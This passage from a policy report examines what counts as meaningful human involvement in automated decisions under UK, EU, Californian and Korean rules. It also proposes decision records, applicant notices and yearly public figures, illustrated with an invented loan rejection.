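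Most of the employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

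The same hiring round could therefore contain both kinds of decision. A manager might weigh a shortlisted candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate was rejected on the score alone. The regulator treats that rejection as solely automated even if a manager clicked the button. So our manager was in the loop for every red application but, in the regulator's view, had no meaningful involvement in rejecting any of them.

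The employers took part voluntarily, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes, so the study can't show how common the problem is. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells services to recruiters, and its survey doesn't show how many of those rejections came from simple rules, such as the "kill questions" that the ICO doesn't count as decisions.

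The regulator lets employers choose between reviewing every candidate properly and applying the safeguards for automated decisions. Reviewing everyone can be expensive. If 7,000 of 10,000 applicants are on the red list and a proper review takes five minutes, the reviews take about 583 hours, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. An employer might reasonably admit that software rejects these applicants and spend some of the money saved on a good appeals process. If applicants know they can appeal, that would protect them better than a manager who clicks through the list.

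### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Human oversight is one of the EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used to select job applicants, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt anyone from the rules. Some systems aren't classed as high-risk because they don't materially influence decisions, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. Hiring software that scores applicants will therefore usually remain high-risk, however carefully a recruiter reads the files.

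Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
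- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The provider builds some of these measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In our example, the software maker would have to enable the manager to understand and reject a red label, and the employer would have to choose a suitable manager and support them.

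Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a person on the loop can satisfy it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions for some police and border work.

#### When it applies

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for hiring tools and most other high-risk systems, and many guides still give that date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains.

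| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that have their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the first date covers all the obligations in the relevant part of the Act, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives both dates. Danish Standards says lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the obligations began. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an EU employer can break the law now by letting software reject applicants without human involvement.

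### California and South Korea

California's privacy regulator has written its test for human involvement into the rules themselves. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of involvement, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

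Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, but those whose reviewers meet all three conditions are exempt from the duties. The law firm Ogletree calls this the "human involvement" exception.

Earlier drafts covered far more systems than the final rules. In 2023 the regulator proposed to include any system that helped a person make a decision "in whole or in part". Its 2024 draft narrowed this to systems that replaced human decisions or were a "key factor" in them, according to National Law Review's *California's privacy regulator had busy November*. If a score was a key factor in a recruiter's choices, the 2024 draft would have applied even if she read every application carefully, whereas that careful reading takes the decision outside the final rules.

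South Korea gives the person affected more choice than the EU does. According to the EDPB's review of Korean law, people there can refuse a fully automated decision, or ask for an explanation of it, if it significantly affects their rights or obligations. The EU's rule, as its regulators read it, prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, so it protects people even if they do nothing. A right to refuse helps only people who know about the decision and object, but it lets those who prefer a quick automated answer accept one.

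### The tests compared

The table compares the tests for what a reviewer must be or do. The GDPR column follows the regulators' guidelines because Article 22 doesn't define human involvement.

| | GDPR | UK draft guidance | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to go against the recommendation | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Understands the system's limits and is aware of automation bias |
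| Information | All available data and additional factors | Data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Whatever is needed to interpret the output |
| Authority | To reject the recommendation | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision | To override the output or stop the system |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum, but deployers must give "necessary support" |
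| Timing | Before the decision is final | Before it is applied, in every case | When making or changing the decision | While the system is in use |
| Result of passing | Article 22 doesn't apply | Articles 22A to 22D don't apply | The rules on automated decisions don't apply | One duty is met and the others remain |

They differ least on authority, which an employer can grant by adding a sentence to a job description. None sets a minimum review time, although a reviewer with 20 seconds per case can't use the knowledge and information required in the other rows. A fixed minimum would be crude because some cases are simple. Regulators could instead ask an organisation to show that its reviewers have enough time for their caseload.

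### Presence or effect

A test of presence depends on whether a suitable person took part. A test of effect depends on whether that person made a difference, or on how far the AI's output determined the result. Presence is easier to prove, but it is weak evidence of who or what really decided.

California's final rule mostly looks at whether a human reviewer is involved. The reviewer must analyse the output, so a manager who only clicks to approve it should fail the test. But a trained recruiter who reads everything and then follows the score every time could pass. The 2024 draft depended more on how much the score influenced the decision.

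The GDPR test has moved in the other direction. The word "solely" suggests a test of whether a human was present, the guidelines added requirements for the quality of the review, and the court in SCHUFA looked at how much the score influenced the decision. SCHUFA provides the clearest test of effect, but the court has not yet said how much influence is too much.

The UK's draft guidance combines the two. Most of its criteria describe the reviewer's abilities and powers, but it also expects a review to have "actual impact on the outcome". Taken literally, this would wrongly discount a review in which someone thinks hard about a case and agrees with the AI. The regulator handled the red list more sensibly by looking at what managers did with the applications.

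Article 14 of the AI Act usually requires only that people be able to oversee the system. A provider could therefore comply fully and sell to an employer whose managers never override anything. The employer's own duties concern whom it appoints to oversee the system and how it supports them. Only the rule on biometric identification requires people to be involved in each decision.

A reviewer's effect on a decision is hard to judge from a single case, because nobody can see what the reviewer would have done if the AI's output had been different. The effect can be seen over many cases. If reviewers accept planted errors as often as correct outputs, their involvement has no effect, whatever their training and authority.

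Even a good test of whether a reviewer changed the outcome would not show whether the change was beneficial. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made the outcome worse, yet they would pass every test in the table. These laws have some value because they protect people from having nobody consider their case, but they don't guarantee a more accurate decision.

### Do these rules ask too much of people?

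Ben Green, who ran some of the risk-score experiments described earlier, thinks laws of this kind rest on a false assumption about what people can do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from several countries and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Human oversight then makes bad systems easier to defend. A government agency can answer complaints about a faulty risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and go on using the score.

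Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad if it covers every kind of review. The Northwell radiologists and the child-welfare screeners often had good reason to depart from an AI's output, but the Claude Code testers approved most of the dangerous commands despite having full authority to refuse. Since results vary this much, a law shouldn't presume that review works, and Green is right to demand evidence. Public approval suits government agencies better than private employers, who could instead give their test results to a regulator.

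In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the person nearest the system takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors rather than on how automation had left them with little practice at such flying.

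The tests in the table could create the same problem in an office. Each requires the reviewer to have authority, which makes her an obvious person to blame, but none guarantees her enough time. If a recruiter with 600 files a week wrongly rejects someone, her employer can show that she was trained and free to decide otherwise. Elish's argument suggests that reviewers should answer only for what they could realistically have noticed and changed.

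Crootof, Kaminski and Price share many of these worries. They warn lawmakers not to assume that a person and a machine will automatically combine the strengths of both. But they don't think the law should give up on human review, because catching errors is only one of the nine roles on their list. A person who is bad at spotting a wrong score may still be good at listening to an applicant or explaining a decision. Lawmakers should therefore name the role they want a person to perform and require the conditions for performing it. The three scholars point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators already treat people and machines as a single system.

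This is a good answer to Green's broadest claim, but naming a role doesn't ensure that anyone performs it. Regulators still need the evidence Green demands, and it should differ by role. They can ask how many planted errors a recruiter finds if her role is to catch scoring errors, or how many applicants she heard from before deciding if her role is to give them a hearing. Article 14 at least states a purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. California's definition doesn't state a role for the reviewer, and none of the four tests requires her to speak to applicants before rejecting them.

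## What should be recorded and disclosed about human involvement?

An organisation should record enough about each decision to make it traceable, meaning that an outsider can work out from the record alone what the AI would have decided, what the person changed, and which weights and thresholds produced the result. The organisation should also explain the decision to the person affected and publish yearly totals.

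A label such as "reviewed by a human" doesn't show an outsider what the reviewer saw, whether the AI's output came first, whether the reviewer could change the result, or whether they did. In the opening example, the label would apply equally to the manager who rejected the whole red list with a click and to the recruiter who reread the applicant's answers.

A label stating that a human was involved doesn't identify the reviewer's task. Frederickson recommends that anyone reporting human involvement specify whether each person verified outputs or made judgements.

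### The decision record

The decision record stores what the AI produced, what the person saw and did, and how these led to the result.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| System version, input data, weights and thresholds | Lets an outsider repeat the calculation after the organisation changes its software or rules |
| AI's output and confidence | Shows what the AI would have decided alone |
| Routing reason | Shows why the case did or didn't go to a person |
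| What the reviewer saw, and in what order | Shows whether they had information of their own and whether they could have anchored on the AI's answer |
| First judgement | Separates the reviewer's opinion from the AI's influence |
| Time spent | Reveals reviews that were too short to be real |
| Final decision and who made it | Shows what the reviewer changed and whom to ask about it |
| Reason for any override | Lets a colleague check that the reason is true and relevant |
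| Nominal and effective weights | Show how much the reviewer's input was meant to count and how much it did |

An input's effective weight is the share of the differences between results that it accounts for, so it can't be calculated from a single case. The record should give the latest figure for cases of the same kind.

An organisation can test its records by giving a random sample to someone who had no part in the decisions. That person applies the stored weights and thresholds to the stored scores and should get the stored result. Some AI systems give different answers to the same input, so the record must contain the original output and the version of the system that produced it.

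The more software a decision passes through, the more the record needs to cover. Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable record that runs from the source data to the effect of the action, with required fields at every stage and an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. Suppose one agent collects an applicant's bank statements and a second summarises them for a loan officer. If the summary leaves out a pay rise, anyone trying to understand the officer's decision will need both the summary and the original statements.

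### A rejected loan in three documents

In an invented example, a woman asks a bank for a loan of €8,000. Software estimates her chance of repaying it, and a loan officer makes a separate estimate before seeing the software's. A formula combines the two estimates, and the officer can override the result if the formula leaves out a decisive fact.

#### The internal record

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
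| System | Repayment model 4.2, with the weights and thresholds in force on 1 March |
| Software's estimate | 71% |
| Routing | Sent to an officer because the estimate was between 60% and 85% |
| Shown first | Application form and 12 months of bank statements |
| Officer's first estimate | 80% |
| Shown next | The software's estimate and its main reason, €3,000 of credit card debt |
| Officer's second estimate | 80% |
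| Time spent | Six minutes before seeing the software's estimate, one minute after |
| Combined estimate | 0.7 × 71 + 0.3 × 80 = 73.7% |
| Threshold for approval | 75% |
| Decision | Rejected, no override |
| Officer's weight | Nominal 30%; effective 16% across last year's reviewed loans |

The software alone would have rejected the applicant, and the officer alone would have approved her. The officer raised the combined estimate by 2.7 points, which wasn't enough to change the result. With equal weights, the combined estimate would have been 75.5% and she would have got the loan, so whoever chose the weights decisively influenced her case.

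A shorter record might contain only the officer's name and the rejection. An outsider would then assume that the officer had agreed with the rejection.

#### The notice to the applicant

> We have declined your application for a loan of €8,000. Our software estimated a 71% chance that you would repay it. A loan officer read your form and bank statements before she saw that figure, and estimated 80%. We give the officer's estimate a weight of 30%, so the combined figure was 73.7%, below the 75% we require. Your €3,000 of credit card debt counted most against you. If it had been €1,500, the software's estimate would have been 73% and we would have approved the loan. If any of this is wrong, or there is something else we should know, you can reply by 30 April. A different officer will look at your case and can change the decision.

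She needs to know that the bank's own officer was in favour if she wants to argue that the bank gave too little weight to the only person who read her statements, though the bank might prefer not to tell her. The second paragraph is probably the most useful to her, because she can check the debt figure and correct it or pay off some of the debt.

#### The yearly public figures

| Decisions in one year | Number |
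|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 |
| Approved by software alone | 11,000 |
| Rejected by software alone | 3,000 |
| Sent to a loan officer | 6,000 |
| Of these, software alone would have rejected | 2,800 |
| Officer's input turned a rejection into an approval | 240 |
| Officer's input turned an approval into a rejection | 120 |
| Rejected after review | 2,680 |
| Appeals against all rejections | 300, of which 90 succeeded |
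| Random check of rejections without an appeal | 16 of 200 were wrong |

This bank could truthfully advertise that loan officers review thousands of applications a year. The figures show that software alone made 53% of the rejections and the officers changed the result in 6% of the cases they saw. The random check suggests that more than 400 people, about 8% of those who were rejected and did not appeal, were also wrongly rejected.

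The totals don't show whether the officers' 360 changes were improvements. To show this, the bank should also report its catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that officers correct) and its spoil rate (the share of the AI's correct outputs that officers wrongly change). It should give the main figures separately for different groups of applicants, except where a group is so small that readers could identify someone.

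### Logs, notices and explanations in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of this information, but very little about what reviewers do.

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The companies that develop these systems (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and the organisations that use them (European Commission's *Article 26*) must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

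Article 12 requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match, but they don't have to record what those people looked at or how long they took. The bank in the loan example could probably comply with a log that recorded the software's 71% but not the officer's 80%.

Six months is also short. If the applicant sued the bank a year later, the log might be gone, unless another law required the bank to keep it longer.

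Article 26 also requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system for a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, makes or assists a decision about them. The requirement still applies when a person reviews the decision, but a single sentence mentioning the software could be enough to meet it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the decision's main elements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* quotes it. The right covers any decision an organisation bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, so careful human review doesn't remove it. A good explanation would have to describe how the person and the software divided the work.

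In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC points out weaknesses in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article applies only where no other EU law already gives a right to an explanation, and it needs official guidelines on what organisations must disclose. BEUC wants those guidelines to encourage organisations to give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain a decision, and to offer explanations without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't realise they can ask.

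#### When these duties begin

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the logging and notice duties for listed uses, like the oversight duties, begin on 2 December 2027. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

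The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amending law didn't change the dates of obligations it didn't specifically address, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. People therefore already have this right on paper, but it may not help them yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 and the exemption for older systems seems to cover it too.

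### What the GDPR adds

People in the EU already have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if a decision about them was solely automated. The Court of Justice set out what this right means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit standing as too weak. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, it sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This information could not explain the refusal, which was based on a wholly different rating of her credit standing.

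An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which everyone got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice's judgment, available on BAILII, instead gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the agency could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The sentence about credit card debt in the loan notice is an explanation of this kind.

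The agency also had to explain why the two results differed. It is therefore risky for an organisation to send people an explanation of its formula without checking that the formula produced the decision.

The judgment's main limitation is that it applies only to solely automated decisions. In the loan example, the 3,000 people whom software rejected alone could demand this explanation. The 2,680 people rejected after a review might not be able to if the review counts as meaningful human involvement, although the Court confirmed that people can use their ordinary right of access to obtain a credit profile. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the UK's specific safeguards, including information about the decision, have the same limit. A bank that reviews decisions meaningfully may therefore owe applicants less explanation than one that reviews nothing.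 Article 86 of the AI Act could eventually fill this gap in the EU.

### Public registers

Some governments publish information about the algorithmic tools they use. The best-known scheme is the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template and public website that the government launched in 2021. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, central government departments must publish a record, or show how they plan to publish one, for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public.

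The UK had published just over 70 algorithmic transparency records by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* contains 136 records from 73 public bodies.

These totals don't show how complete the register is. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. That excludes newer tools, tools nobody identified and those of the many agencies attached to departments. The recorded tools also vary in how much they affect individuals. Examples in the Data in government blog's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) include both a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to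 visit and the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts.

A register describes tools, so it can't show what happened in one person's case. A person denied a benefit could learn from it that officials review a tool's recommendations, but not whether an official had read their file.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments must assess each system's likely impact, grade it from one to four and publish the results. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The public can therefore see who is supposed to decide, but a department would need decision records to show how much that person contributed.

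Australia's experience shows that a duty to publish can achieve little without enforcement. Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. University of Sydney researchers found that the statements were often hard to locate and that some did not meet the official standard, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). They found no statement for 30 bodies that the duty might have covered, although the responsible agency considered those bodies exempt. They recommend a single website, a list of the bodies that must comply, and a stricter standard that empty statements cannot meet.

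### Research and peer review

Researchers also need to disclose how people and AI shared the work, because readers rely on this to judge the results. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting trials of medical AI, recommends that researchers describe how people handled the input data and how the system's output contributed to decisions. This describes the procedure for the whole trial, but readers would also need totals like those the bank publishes to learn how often doctors changed their minds and in which direction.

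The main problem in peer review is that nobody knows how much AI people use. Several journals restrict AI because of concerns about confidentiality, accountability and accuracy, but some reviewers use it privately anyway. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, call this "shadow AI" and warn that reviewers who consult similar models will make similar mistakes.

Suppose three reviewers each see the same AI assessment of a paper and give it a weight of 0.4 in their own score. When the editor averages the three scores, the AI assessment has a total weight of 0.4 and each reviewer's own judgment has 0.2. The editor thinks she has three independent opinions, but the AI assessment, which she may not know about, counts twice as much as any one reviewer's judgment.

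Bhargava and colleagues suggest that journals provide their own AI reviewer, log its output and let authors respond before people review the paper. The AI's assessment would inform the editor's decision but not determine it. With good logs, a journal could estimate how accurate the AI is and how much it leads reviewers to make similar errors. This is still a proposal, and reviewers could continue to use other AI tools in private.

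### Does disclosure change trust or appeals?

Telling people that AI was involved can make them trust the work less, even when they can't tell which work it affected. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski asked 73 people to rate the quality of peer reviews written by people, AI systems or both together on a scale from 0 to 5. Half the raters learned that AI might have been involved and tried to spot the AI-written reviews.

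Raters who were warned about AI use gave an average score of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others, but accuracy in spotting AI-written reviews was only 39%. Reviews that people wrote with AI help averaged between 3.5 and 4.2, depending on the tool, compared with 3.3 for those that people wrote alone. A vague warning may therefore make people distrust good work as well as bad.

This is weak evidence about disclosure, because looking for signs of AI could have made the raters more critical. The researchers also work for the company that made one of the tools. Nobody in the experiment received a specific account of what the person and the AI had each done, which might have had a different effect.

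Disclosure can rightly lower trust, for example when people learn that an organisation's reviewers approve everything. A disclosure works well if it raises trust in good review and lowers it in bad review, so a study would need to compare its effects on both.

When people receive the information also matters. In UK government research, participants wanted it before or during their contact with an algorithm if they thought a lot was at stake, and expected less information when the risk seemed low (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*). Consultations on the UK standard suggested that the public may not look for it themselves, according to Open Government Partnership. A notice sent with the decision will therefore probably reach far more of the people affected than a register will, although journalists and researchers can use the register on their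 behalf.

Much less is known about how the detail in a notice affects appeals. An organisation could test this by sending a detailed notice to a random half of the people it rejects and a short one to the rest. Suppose 3% of those who get the short notice appeal, and 30% of their appeals succeed. If the detailed notice raises the appeal rate to 6% and the success rate stays the same, twice as many people get a wrong decision corrected. If the success rate falls to 15%, the organisation handles twice as many appeals but corrects no more decisions.

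### Gaming and trade secrets

People may use an explanation to manipulate the result. Instead of paying off half her card debt, which would make her a safer borrower, the loan applicant could move it to an account the bank can't see. The bank can reduce this risk by basing its explanations mainly on facts it can verify. Fraud-detection tools need more secrecy, since a list of the warning signs would help people avoid detection. The organisation can still publish how many accusations a person reviewed and how many turned out to be wrong.

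Organisations can also game their figures. A bank that wants to report more human involvement could send its officers thousands of applications that nobody would reject. Publishing separate figures for rejections makes this harder.

Companies often refuse to explain a score because the formula is a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to withhold information for this reason must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The ruling also meant that Austria couldn't keep a law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

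This is a reasonable compromise for a serious dispute, but it is too slow for thousands of routine rejections. Most applicants don't need the formula. The loan notice gives two weights, one threshold and the effect of one factor. A competitor who collected enough notices might be able to reconstruct a simple formula, but they could learn much the same by submitting test applications.

### Surveillance of reviewers

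Managers can also use a detailed decision record to monitor reviewers. If they can see how many minutes each officer spends on a case, they may press the slower ones to hurry, which would defeat the purpose of recording the time. Officers may also find it safer to follow the software if they know that every override is recorded under their name.

The bank should therefore limit who can see these details. It can report review times for whole teams, and open an individual officer's records only for an appeal or an audit. It should tell officers what it records, and it shouldn't base their pay on speed or on how often they override the AI. But it can't make the records fully anonymous, because someone investigating an appeal may need to ask the officer what happened.

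Review times are also easy to fake, since an officer can leave a file open while doing something else. The share of planted errors that officers catch is better evidence of careful review.

### Cost and reasons written afterwards

Software can fill in most of the decision record automatically. If entering a first estimate and a reason takes an officer one extra minute, the 6,000 reviews in the loan example would take 100 more hours a year, which is little extra work for a bank. A small employer could limit the work by keeping full records only of its rejections and a random sample of its approvals.

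Storing records of human involvement creates a privacy risk, because they contain sensitive details about people who may never deal with the organisation again. The organisation can reduce the risk by linking to the exact version of each document instead of storing another copy, and by deleting the record once the deadlines for appeals and legal claims have passed.

A harder problem is that officers can make up reasons after deciding. The system can partly prevent this by saving the officer's estimate and the fact that most influenced it before showing her the software's answer, so she can't later change them to fit. It should also keep the original when someone edits a reason, and mark any reason that an AI drafted.

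None of this proves what the officer was thinking. The bank can be more certain about the part of the decision that came from a formula, because anyone with the record can change the card debt from €3,000 to €1,500, rerun the same version of the software and check whether the applicant would have got the loan.
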